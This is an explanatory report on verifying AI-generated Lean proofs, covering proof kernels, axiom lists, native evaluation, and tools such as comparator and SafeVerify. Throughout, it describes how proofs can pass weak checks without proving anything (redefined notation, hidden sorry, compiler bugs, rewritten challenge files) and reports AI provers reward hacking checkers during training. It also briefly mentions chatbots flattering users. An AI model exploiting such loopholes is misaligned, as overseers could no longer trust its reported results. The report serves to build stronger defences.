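# Checking AI-generated formal proofs and settling disputes over their validity

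## What it means for a computer to check a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in an artificial language so exact that a computer can check every step of an argument against fixed rules of logic. A user states a claim in that language and supplies a proof, which the program accepts or rejects. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started the first project of this kind, Automath, in the late 1960s. For decades, only a small community used the method because it took so much labour. In the mid-2000s, Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a full working week.

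AI systems now write formal proofs far faster than that, and at lengths nobody will ever read. The AI company Anthropic has produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines of code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes running out of memory when he tried to check it on his own computer. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. Anyone who believes the theorem because of this proof hasn't followed the argument and is relying on the program that checked it, and on knowing exactly what that program checked.

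In this report, the *proposer* is the person or AI system that submits a formal proof. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the proof, or the party running that program.

### Pollack's question

Pollack (1997) begins *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* by asking how someone who is given computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can use them as evidence that the theorem is true.

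He answers by splitting the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files really contain a derivation that obeys the rules of the stated logic, which a machine can settle. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end of the derivation means what Fermat's Last Theorem means. A person has to judge this, because a machine can't settle whether a formula matches a statement in ordinary mathematical language.

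On Pollack's account, the person needs to read only the assumptions the proof leaves outstanding, the formal statement (the claim as written in the proof language), and the definitions that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The person can skip the lemmas and auxiliary constructions in between because the checker verifies them.

Buzzard gives an example of why even one line deserves the attention. The following is a legitimate piece of Lean, the proof assistant that most AI provers use:

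```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ" looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement false therefore tends to come to light when the proposer fails to prove it. A mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker than intended may go unnoticed, because the statement can still be proved.

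### One small theorem, from source text to kernel

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, with the aim, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, of joining a small and independently implementable core to the convenience of automated tools. The official tutorial, in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, has a theorem small enough to follow all the way through. In the version below, the notes after each double dash are comments, which Lean ignores:

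```
theorem test (p q : Prop)   -- any two propositions
    (hp : p) (hq : q) :     -- a proof of each
    p ∧ q ∧ p := by         -- the claim
  apply And.intro           -- split the goal in two
  · exact hp                -- left half
  · apply And.intro         -- right half: split again
    · exact hq
    · exact hp
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement. It means that for any two propositions p and q, given a proof of p (named `hp`) and a proof of q (named `hq`), "p and q and p" holds. The sign ∧ means "and", and Lean groups the expression as p ∧ (q ∧ p).

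The statement depends on a *definition*. Lean's library defines "A and B" so that a proof of it consists of a proof of A and a proof of B, which `And.intro` combines into a pair. With a different definition of ∧, the same text would mean something different. An *axiom* is a statement that the system accepts as true without proof. Lean has three standard axioms (the axiom of choice, a principle that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule for quotients), and this theorem needs none of them.

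The lines after the word `by` are *tactics*, instructions for constructing a proof. The first `apply And.intro` replaces the goal p ∧ (q ∧ p) with two smaller goals, p and q ∧ p. The command `exact hp` proves the first goal by supplying `hp`, the proof of p we already have. The second `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, and two more `exact` commands prove these.

What happens next takes several stages, which the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Lean expands abbreviations. Then the *elaborator*, a large body of code, runs the tactics, fills in whatever the author left implicit, and translates the result into a much simpler core language. For this theorem the output is one line:

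```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

This is the *proof term*, the complete low-level proof. It is a function that takes p, q and their proofs, `hp` and `hq`, and returns a pair whose left half is `hp` and whose right half is another pair, `hq` with `hp`. In Lean, a proposition is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type its author declared.

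The *kernel*, the small part of Lean that does this, works from the inside out. `hq` has type q and `hp` has type p, so the inner pair has type q ∧ p. Pairing `hp` with that gives a term of type p ∧ (q ∧ p). Wrapping this term in a function of four arguments gives the type "for all p and q, if p, and if q, then p ∧ (q ∧ p)". The kernel then compares this type with the formal statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by the developer ammkrn for people who want to write their own checkers, treats this comparison as the whole test of correctness. The two must agree once the kernel has unfolded definitions and carried out any calculations. Here they agree, so Lean adds `test` to its proved theorems. If a faulty tactic had produced a term with `hq` in the first position, the kernel would have found q where the statement has p and rejected the term.

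The kernel checks only the proof term, not the tactics that produced it. The tutorial gives a shorter script for the same theorem that yields exactly the same term. A user could also have typed the term directly, or an AI system could have generated it. Naskrecki explains to mathematics students in *Introduction to Lean* that the tens of thousands of lines in the elaborator and tactic framework could all contain bugs without endangering the logic, as long as the resulting term passes the kernel's check.

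Proofs of research mathematics go through the same stages on a larger scale. Their terms cite earlier theorems by name instead of copying them out, which keeps a library like Mathlib, with about 283,000 theorems in 2026, manageable. The kernel also does part of the checking by calculation. In Naskrecki's example, 2 + 2 = 4, the proof term can be tiny because the kernel evaluates the sum itself, so the length of a term is a poor guide to the work of checking it.

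### The de Bruijn criterion and the trusted base

Separating proof search from proof checking works because checking is much easier. No general procedure can decide whether a statement has a proof, but a program can mechanically check whether a given object proves a given statement, and that program can be short even when the proof fills megabytes. De Bruijn stressed why this matters for reliability, and Barendregt and Wiedijk turned his point into a definition, under which a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small, independent program can recheck its proofs. A doubter can then read that program, or write another one, instead of trusting the original system.

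Lean is designed to meet this standard. Its own kernel is written in C++, and other developers have written kernels in Rust and in Lean itself. An export tool writes proof terms to a file that any of these kernels can read.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for acceptance to imply that the formal statement is proved. For an exported Lean proof, ammkrn lists the soundness of the logic, the checker's code, the compiler or interpreter that runs the checker, and the underlying operating system and hardware, but not tactics. The size of the trusted base matters. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, who co-wrote an early automatic prover called NQTHM, that for years anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer than they were.

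The elaborator is outside the trusted base, but the kernel can't catch all of its errors. The elaborator translates both the proof and the statement into the core language. If it turns the proof into nonsense, the kernel rejects the result. But if unusual notation leads the elaborator to turn the statement into a different one, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Pollack pointed out in 1997 that a reader sees a string of characters while the checker works on an internal structure, and that a reader who doesn't understand how the two correspond learns nothing from the verdict.

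Some proof assistants keep theorems but not their proofs. Robin Milner's first system, at Stanford in 1972, filled the memory of a computer that could address little more than a megabyte, so he decided that its successor, Edinburgh LCF, would discard the proofs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that the program has a special data type called "theorem", and that only a handful of kernel functions, one for each rule of logic, can create a value of that type. Any theorem in the system must therefore have come from the rules. But an outsider has no stored proof to recheck, and so has to trust the kernel. This is a real disadvantage in a dispute, because the two parties can't each run their own checker on the same proof term. They must instead rerun the proposer's script in the proposer's system, unless somebody has added a way to record the steps.

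Paulson thinks legibility matters more than the argument over stored proofs. He wants scripts that a mathematician with no faith in computers can follow, and he points out that a readable proof can expose a wrong definition, because the steps don't go the way an expert expects. His argument is good, but it is hard to apply to 13 million lines.

Besides Lean, four systems come up repeatedly in work on checking:

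- Rocq, which went by the name Coq until 2025, rests on a type theory related to Lean's and likewise produces proof terms.
- Isabelle descends from Milner's LCF and, as Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, describe it, combines automatic proof search with a structured, readable proof language.
- HOL Light, by John Harrison, is another LCF descendant, with a kernel of fewer than 500 lines according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.
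- Metamath, by Norman Megill, has almost no built-in logic: its checker does little more than substitute expressions for variables, and the axioms, usually those of set theory, come with the input.

Their logics are not the same, so a proof from one does not simply carry over to another.

### The chain from claim to machine

The claim that a theorem is true because a computer checked it depends on seven things. The table uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example.

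| Link | For Fermat's Last Theorem | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal claim | No positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2 | Mathematicians' shared understanding |
| Formal statement | One or two lines of Lean | A person who compares it with the informal claim |
| Definitions beneath it | Natural numbers, addition, powers | A person who reads them, or a well-used library |
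| Proof term | What the elaborator builds from the proposer's files | The kernel |
| Checker | Lean's kernel or an independent one | Readers of its code, and other checkers |
| Logic | Lean's type theory with its permitted axioms | Mathematical study of the rules |
| Machine | Compiler, operating system, processor | Repeat runs on different equipment |

The kernel checks whether the proof term proves the formal statement. It also checks that the definitions and axioms are well formed, but otherwise takes them as given. It does not check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim, a property called *statement fidelity*.

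The definitions needed for Fermat are few and familiar, but for other theorems they can be thousands of times longer than the statement. According to Xena, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied in November 2026 on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Pollack's reading list is short only when a trusted library already defines the concepts.

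Faults in the computer or compiler are the least troubling source of doubt. Pollack considers it unlikely that such a fault would make a checker accept a bad proof, and he does not believe that independent platforms would all make the same mistake. He worries more about the checking program, because its errors go with it to every platform. His worry is justified, since kernels have had soundness bugs, errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of one in July 2026.

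Pollack also admits that relying on a machine leaves a philosophical problem unsolved. He had hoped to base belief in a formal proof on the same kind of understanding that supports belief in an ordinary one. But a processor is a physical object, and confidence in it comes from physics and experiment. Formally verifying the whole computer would not help, because the verification would be another enormous proof that needed checking.

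In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis objected that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, through discussion and reuse, while a machine-checked proof can only be believed blindly or not at all. Pollack agrees that belief develops gradually but denies that machine-checked proofs leave only those two options. Different people can recheck a formal proof with different programs, which he considers the same social process applied to a different object.

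### Honest and malicious proofs

How much of the chain needs active defence depends on who might be trying to subvert it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest submissions from malicious ones. An *honest* proof attempt aims to create a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and so may the tactics it uses, but it contains no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. *Malicious* code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the system. The manual puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious class.

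The manual's word "malicious" is best read as a specification of what the check must withstand, whether or not the prover intends to deceive. Tactics in a Lean file are programs that run while Lean builds the file, and they can perform arbitrary actions on the user's computer. They can also add notation that changes how a statement reads. People who want a valid proof do not write code to subvert the checker by accident, so Lean's everyday checks are enough for their work. Those checks may not be enough for an AI prover, because if its training rewards acceptance by the checker, exploiting a loophole earns the same reward as finding a proof. AI researchers call this pattern reward hacking.

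For any proof that may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which rechecks the submission against a separate, trusted copy of the formal statement. It lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases, along with proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. A proof reviewed by a competent person would no longer need to be treated as possibly malicious, but nobody is going to review 13 million lines, so a proof of that length has to pass a check that would withstand deliberate cheating.

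## The levels of checking, from a green tick to a sandboxed recheck

Lean's manual lists the ways of checking a proof from weakest to strongest: ticks in the editor, a list of the axioms the proof uses, a replay of the stored proofs, and comparator. Ticks are not enough for proofs written by AI provers, some of which have produced "proofs" that passed a weak check but proved nothing.

### Ticks in the editor

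The editor shows a blue double tick next to a theorem once Lean has finished checking in the background and the kernel has accepted the theorem. The tick rules out unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in tactics. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance.

A green tick is little evidence that the lemmas and axioms a theorem depends on are sound. Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which lets them sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later. A theorem whose own proof contains `sorry` gets a warning instead of a clean tick, but a theorem still gets the tick if it cites a lemma whose proof is `sorry` or relies on a false axiom in an imported file. Anyone who relies on the tick is therefore trusting every imported library.

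### The list of axioms

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, through however many lemmas. An ordinary proof should show at most three:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, this axiom supplies one. It is Lean's version of the axiom of choice.
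- `Quot.sound`: when a user groups objects into classes of equivalent ones, equivalent objects give the same class, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

Lean's *Axioms* describes these three as known not to lead to a contradiction. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Lean turns `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, so the command reveals a gap in any lemma the theorem depends on. Axioms the proposer added appear under their own names. These can be reasonable, for instance when a paper assumes a known result that nobody has formalised yet, but the theorem then holds only if the axiom does.

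Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) warn in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that if a problem file declares the claim to be proved as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom. Their automatic checkers flagged 199 uses of an axiom or `sorry` in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems.

The list of axioms can be wrong. The command that prints it runs inside the same copy of Lean that ran the proposer's tactics, so hostile code in the file can change how it behaves. The command has also had an accidental bug. Release notes in the Lean Language Reference record a fix for it, and say it could leave an axiom off the list when the only reference to that axiom came from another axiom.

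The list of axioms also doesn't reveal a change in what the statement means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives the example of a file that redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel accepts the proof because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, and the list of axioms is clean.

### Native evaluation

An entry with `_native` in its name means that the proof uses *native evaluation*. Many claims can be settled by a calculation, such as whether some large number is prime. The kernel can do these calculations, but slowly, so the tactic `native_decide` has Lean's compiler turn the calculation into fast machine code and runs it. If the answer is "true", the tactic adds an axiom asserting that answer, and the kernel never repeats the calculation.

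This adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. It also adds every place where a library tells the compiler to swap a function for a faster version, because a proof is safe only if the two versions always agree. In the discussion Rute opened, Niels Voss estimated that Lean has hundreds of these swaps and thought it very unlikely that all of them were right. In *Trusting native_decide*, Voss (2025) guessed that formally verifying the compiler might take tens of millions of dollars' worth of labour.

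*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a later disagreement, in which Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it gave different answers. The firm's researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and they combined the two answers into a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they got Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue ticks beside it. The list of axioms showed the problem, because it had a fourth entry, from `native_decide`. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

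Up to Lean 4.28, the axiom list showed the same general entries for native evaluation however many calculations a proof relied on the compiler to do. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that each calculation now gets its own axiom, and that clicking the axiom's name leads to the tactic that added it. Readers can now see exactly which calculations a proof relies on the compiler for.

Using native evaluation isn't cheating, but a proof that uses it counts only if the two sides have agreed to trust the compiler. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 197 published proofs by the AI prover Kimina-Prover-72B. All 197 pass if you trust the compiler, and 186 pass if you don't, because the other 11 call `native_decide`.

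### Replaying the stored proofs

When Lean builds a project, it stores the finished declarations, including the proof terms, in `.olean` files. The tool lean4checker reads these files and runs the declarations through the kernel again.

Replay catches two kinds of problem. Code in a Lean file can write a theorem directly into Lean's records without the kernel checking it, and Lean can make bookkeeping mistakes, for example when it processes several proofs at once. With the option `--fresh`, lean4checker also replays the imported libraries. Users who are willing to trust some libraries can save time by omitting this option. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion opened by Rute (2025), Mario Carneiro, who wrote an independent checker for Lean, explained that if each file is correct provided its imports are, and somebody has checked every file, then the whole project is correct.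 The checker can therefore process the files in parallel.

But lean4checker assumes that the `.olean` files are well formed, and an attacker could craft one that isn't. Someone also has to build the project first, which runs the proposer's code on the checker's computer. If that code tampers with Lean, there is little reason to trust any later result from that computer. lean4checker also has no record of what the proposer was supposed to prove, so it passes both the false sum with the redefined plus sign and a file that doesn't contain the theorem.

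### The DeepSeek proofs

A real case of a missing theorem came up in 2025. On 30 April, news reached the Lean community's forum that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had solved a record 49 problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems. A day later, in Jiang's (2025) thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, the user Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs printed in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance.

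`apply?` searches the library for a theorem that would finish the current goal. If it finds none, it prints suggestions and inserts the placeholder `sorry` so that the user can carry on working. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete, but in Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, the warning could fail to appear. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) explains why. The inserted `sorry` could suppress the message for a second error in the same proof. That error also stopped Lean from recording the theorem, so Lean never reached the step that warns about `sorry`, and the user saw neither an error nor a warning.

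The build succeeded, and lean4checker found nothing wrong because there was nothing to check. Listing the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem indirectly, since Lean would have given an error that no theorem of that name existed. An autograder that Rob Lewis had written for students' homework also caught the problem. It looks for the assigned theorem in the submission, and it reported that the theorem was missing.

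Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classified the fault as a dropped error message rather than a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Lean 4.13 had already removed the original form. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current version, and the developers fixed it for 4.20.

The effect on DeepSeek's results was small. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) counted at least three bad proofs, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. Rute expected the miniF2F score to fall by less than a percentage point. Yang and colleagues later found no bad proofs among 438 that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F. This seems to conflict with the bad miniF2F proof that users had found, unless DeepSeek had replaced the file in the meantime.

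People were worried by how ordinary the proof looked. A standard tactic had been enough to let a theorem bypass the kernel. Until then, as Rute wrote when he called for an official checker, people had assumed that this could happen only if someone wrote special code to do it.

### Comparator, step by step

Rute wanted a tool that would compare a submitted proof with a separate reference copy of the statement. By October 2025 the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, was building one. Rute (2025) asked in *FRO's new verifier* how it worked. Its developer, Henrik Böving, explained that the tool was designed to treat one file as completely trusted and the other as possibly "arbitrarily evil".

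The trusted one is the *challenge file*, which holds the formal statement with its proof left blank. For the small theorem in the previous section it would be:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) :
    p ∧ q ∧ p := sorry
```

The proposer supplies a *solution file* with the same theorem, a real proof, and whatever lemmas the proof needs. A short settings file names the theorems to check and the axioms to permit, usually the standard three. The documentation of *Comparator* then sets out these steps:

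1. Lean builds the challenge file inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where programs can read files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build folder.
2. A separate program, lean4export, turns the compiled challenge into text that lists its declarations. It too runs in a sandbox.
3. Lean and lean4export do the same with the solution. Any hostile code runs here.
4. Comparator takes each theorem's statement and collects the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on to the bottom. All of them must be the same in both exports.
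5. Comparator checks that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
6. The kernel replays the whole exported solution, including the parts of Mathlib it relies on.

The export to text matters because Lean loads an `.olean` file straight into memory and follows whatever pointers it contains, so a malicious file could exploit the program that opens it. In comparator, such a file can at most take over the export program, which only passes text along and can't report whether the proof is valid. This separation protected comparator from a kernel bug described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel.

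The earlier tricks fail at different steps. The redefined plus sign fails the comparison of definitions, and a theorem that someone slipped past the kernel fails the replay. Comparator also seems to address the `apply?` bug, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues list it among the problems that comparator doesn't address. As Böving pointed out, comparator accepts only what it finds in the exported solution, and the DeepSeek theorems would not have been there.

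A proof that uses an extra axiom fails at step 5. The instructions for *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, call for running comparator on every proof and permit only the three standard axioms.

Comparator can also reject good proofs. It compares statements symbol by symbol in Lean's core language, so two statements that mean the same thing won't match if they translate into that language differently. The proposer can then use the original theorem as a lemma to prove the challenge's exact statement. Rute suggests the same method for a proof that never had a challenge file. Someone who hasn't looked at the solution writes the statement afresh, and the old proof has to establish the new statement.

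### What comparator still assumes

A positive result from comparator rests on several assumptions, which the manual and the tool's documentation list between them:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator's own code is correct. Without the protective layers, its checking logic came to 176 lines in October 2025.
- The sandbox holds. The sandboxing program had a known weakness, which the recommended command works around until a fix arrives in Linux 7.1. A checker who has obtained the solution already built, by some safe route, can do without the sandbox.
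- The kernels don't all share a bug. Early versions of comparator used only Lean's own kernel by default. The newest manual tells anyone who suspects malice to add the option `--paranoid`, which requires several independently written kernels to agree.
- The challenge file means what its author intended, and everything it imports is trustworthy.
- The person running the check has followed the instructions. They must control the project's build settings, must not run comparator from a privileged account, and must not have compiled the solution beforehand.

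The ban on compiling is easy to break by accident, because opening a Lean file in an editor is enough to run the code in it. Someone who looks through a suspicious proof this way, on the same computer and before running comparator, has broken the ban. Code in the solution could then have rewritten the challenge file, and comparator would check the wrong claim.

When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, the challenge file also leaves a definition blank for the proposer to fill in. Suppose the challenge asks whether a conjecture is true by requiring a proof of "the conjecture holds if and only if *answer*". The proposer is supposed to fill in "true" or "false", but could fill in the conjecture itself, which would make the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a person or another program to check every such answer separately.

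### SafeVerify and verify_proof

Two other tools compare a proof with a reference statement. *SafeVerify*, written by a developer known as GasStationManager, predates comparator, and the maintainers of PutnamBench have used it to verify some leaderboard submissions. The company Axiom offers *verify_proof* as part of an online service for AI developers who need to check proofs in bulk.

| | Comparator | SafeVerify | verify_proof |
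|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Challenge and solution as source files | Two compiled `.olean` files | Statement and proof as source text |
| Test of the statement | Exact match, down to the lowest definition | Same name, kind and type, and the same content for finished definitions | By default, a match after the kernel has simplified both |
| Imported libraries | Replays them | Trusts them | Substitutes a standard set by default |
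| Proposer's code | Runs in a sandbox | Has already run, so the user must provide a sandbox | Runs in a Lean environment that the tool trusts |
| Native evaluation | Only if the user permits the axioms | No | Only if the user allows it |

SafeVerify trusts imports, so it would not replay a file that the proposer wrote and then imported. This matters for long AI proofs, which usually spread over many files. Rute's remedy in September 2025 was to run both lean4checker, to replay every file, and SafeVerify, to compare the statement.

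Axiom, which makes verify_proof, warns that a sufficiently creative adversary can make an invalid proof pass. It does not expect to fix this, and it directs users with untrusted code to slower tools. The advantage of verify_proof is its speed, and an example in its documentation, for a trivial theorem, takes 160 milliseconds. Böving ran comparator on a proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which took 20 seconds on one processor core, including a recheck of Mathlib.

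Twenty seconds is a short wait for a final verdict, and comparator is now commonly used to judge AI proofs. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses it to verify solutions automatically. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, gives each AI agent a disposable copy of a comparator project. The agent can read the challenge and the settings, but only its submission files count, so editing the challenge doesn't help it.

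### When acceptance is the training reward

Labs train many provers by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever is rewarded. When the reward is acceptance by a checker, this encourages the reward hacking described in the previous section, because the model only has to exploit a flaw by chance once or twice for training to reinforce that behavior.

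Gittis (2025) reported in *Potential tactic bug* that his model's score on miniF2F had jumped to 99.83%, with every proof relying on the same bug in one tactic. Lean's information panel, where Gittis had always looked, showed that no goals remained. The kernel had rejected the proofs, but that error appeared beside the theorem's name. A working kernel doesn't help if the reward comes from another signal.

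The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model still produces some proofs that pass the usual scan for `sorry` but depend on `sorryAx`. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found them by running the model on PutnamBench and inspecting the axioms behind every proof that compiled. The table shows how many successes this audit removed when the model wrote whole proofs on its own and when it was guided by a search program whose reward was based partly on the compiler's verdict.

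| Attempts per problem | Whole proofs | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher numbers to the search. Still, one would expect a search that rewards whatever compiles to produce more bad proofs, and both columns grow with the number of attempts. The strongest model in their tests solved 18 of the 659 problems with 32 whole-proof attempts per problem, so even four false successes would distort a score badly.

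A strict check run only at the end corrects the score, but the model has still spent its training learning something useless. GasStationManager therefore advised labs to build the safest possible checker into training. Jannis Limperg, who works on such training, pointed out that expensive graphics processors sit idle while each batch of proofs is checked, and Böving guessed that a check would have to take a second or less. The strict check only needs to run on proofs that already compile, which reduces the average checking time when most attempts fail.

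Böving also suggested that Comparator could treat theorems from a trusted library as permitted axioms and skip their proofs, which would avoid most of the work of rechecking Mathlib. He was reluctant to add this fast mode to the official tool, because "it passed comparator" would no longer have a single meaning. Rute expected people to build a fast version anyway, and wanted the slow version kept for published results and for any contract that pays for a proof. Voss asked only that the fast version have a different name.

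## Fixing the statement, axioms and checker in advance

Comparator checks a proof against a challenge file, a list of permitted axioms and a set of kernels. A proposer who chooses these after finishing the proof can pick ones that the proof already satisfies. A *checking standard* is a written list of these choices that both sides accept before any proof arrives. If they later disagree about a proof, each complaint concerns one entry on the list, and it is usually clear who can settle it.

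### What the standard has to contain

The list needs six entries: the formal statement, the library version, the allowed axioms, the logic, the checkers and the resource limits.

The formal statement should be given as a complete challenge file, because the text of a theorem doesn't fully determine how Lean interprets it. In Rute's (2025) discussion *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Thomas Zhu, who worked on the AI prover Seed-Prover, reported that a standard header line above a theorem, such as `open Classical`, could change the statement enough that it no longer matched the original. Zhu's team had to inspect those cases by hand.

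The library version should be an exact commit, one identified snapshot of the library. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have a verified proof, says that Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib changes many times a day. A standalone file that compiles on its author's computer may therefore fail on everyone else's. The guide calls for a repository, whose settings files record the versions.

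An experiment in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025) shows why the axioms belong on the list. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 300 problems from six benchmarks and produced 139 proofs that compiled without `sorry`, but SafeVerify rejected 21 of them. Most of the rejections in Patel's tests came from native evaluation, which Patel had never heard of and so had not told the models to avoid. Some uses were harmless, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, but in one case the model answered a Putnam counting problem by having the compiler count every possibility. The two sides should decide whether such a computation counts as a solution before anyone submits a proof.

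Lean users seldom write down the logic because it comes with the system, but it limits what anyone can prove in Lean. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of how many integer-sequence conjectures language models can prove, points out that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms. In that case, nobody can prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

The last two entries, checkers and resource limits, matter when a checker stops without giving a verdict. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Sutherland (2026) ran a range of checkers on it and lists the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two checkers that came with Lean 4.36 couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its data types, but a newer build of one of them accepted it. Another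 checker, lean4lean, went through the proof's 175,187 modules and hit its default limit on computation steps in five of them. All five passed once Sutherland raised the limit. A critic could have reported any of these stops as a failed check, and refuting that would require a record of the versions and limits used.

### The December 2025 discussion

Lean users argued over such a standard at the end of 2025, in a thread that Rute (2025) titled *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. Amateurs had begun to offer Lean code as evidence that they had solved famous problems. Professional mathematicians who didn't know Lean well were having AI translate their proofs into it, and AI systems were proving new theorems themselves. Rute thought the community had no clear notion of what made a Lean proof correct when its author might be wrong or trying to cheat. He asked for three things:

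- documentation of what the community expects from someone who claims to have proved a theorem in Lean
- hard testing of comparator, so that it would be ready when an important proof arrived
- serious thought about how to specify target theorems, so that anyone could check that a proof had reached its target

Elliot Glazer wanted something simpler still, with every open problem in its own file, ready to paste into Lean's online editor. Anyone who received a supposed solution could then reply that the file didn't compile, that the code had changed the statement, or that it assumed certain axioms. Rute suspected that this would mostly help with cranks, since a serious author can supply a working repository, but he liked that both sides would see the same output. Glazer answered that serious mathematicians were confused too, and that a referee might receive a paper that leaves a technical lemma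 to Lean and not know what to check.

Even when the author is honest and helpful, an average referee will struggle to tell whether a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint. Timothy Chow thought this problem was much harder than checking the formal statement of a famous conjecture, and proposed to set it aside. Fixing the standard in advance doesn't help the referee much, because the lemma is new and its author usually writes both the lemma and the Lean theorem. With a famous conjecture, many people knew the statement before the proof existed.

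Chow also asked people to name the adversary they had in mind. He contrasted a government that promotes a rigged cryptographic design, a persuasive AI model that finds subtle bugs, and a person who refuses to admit a mistake. No procedure stops all of them, and the choice of adversary determines how much checking the standard must require, from a clean build to a sandbox with several kernels. Chow suggested Gordeev and Haeusler's claimed proof that NP and PSPACE, two classes of computing problems, are equal as a test case, although he didn't expect the proof to be correct. Haeusler was trying to formalise the argument, and Chow thought he might concede if it kept failing in Lean, in which case a standard could settle the dispute.

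Kevin Buzzard doubted that guidance would reach the people who needed it most. He wrote that cranks wouldn't read it because they believed their chatbots, which flattered them. Patrick Stevens suggested adding a copy button to the guide, so that the standard reply could be to ask the person to paste the page into their chatbot. Buzzard is probably right about the cranks, but his objection applies mainly to the documentation. The other two requests help whoever has to answer a claim, even if the person who made it doesn't read the documentation.

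### A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Glazer sketched a web page with a single text box that would accept a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof compiled and used only standard axioms, the page would congratulate the proof's author. Otherwise, it would show the first error that applied from a fixed, ordered list.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. Mathlib already has a statement of it, shown here with comments added:

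```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- every complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- where zeta is zero,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- except -2, -4, -6, ...
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and except 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- has real part 1/2
```

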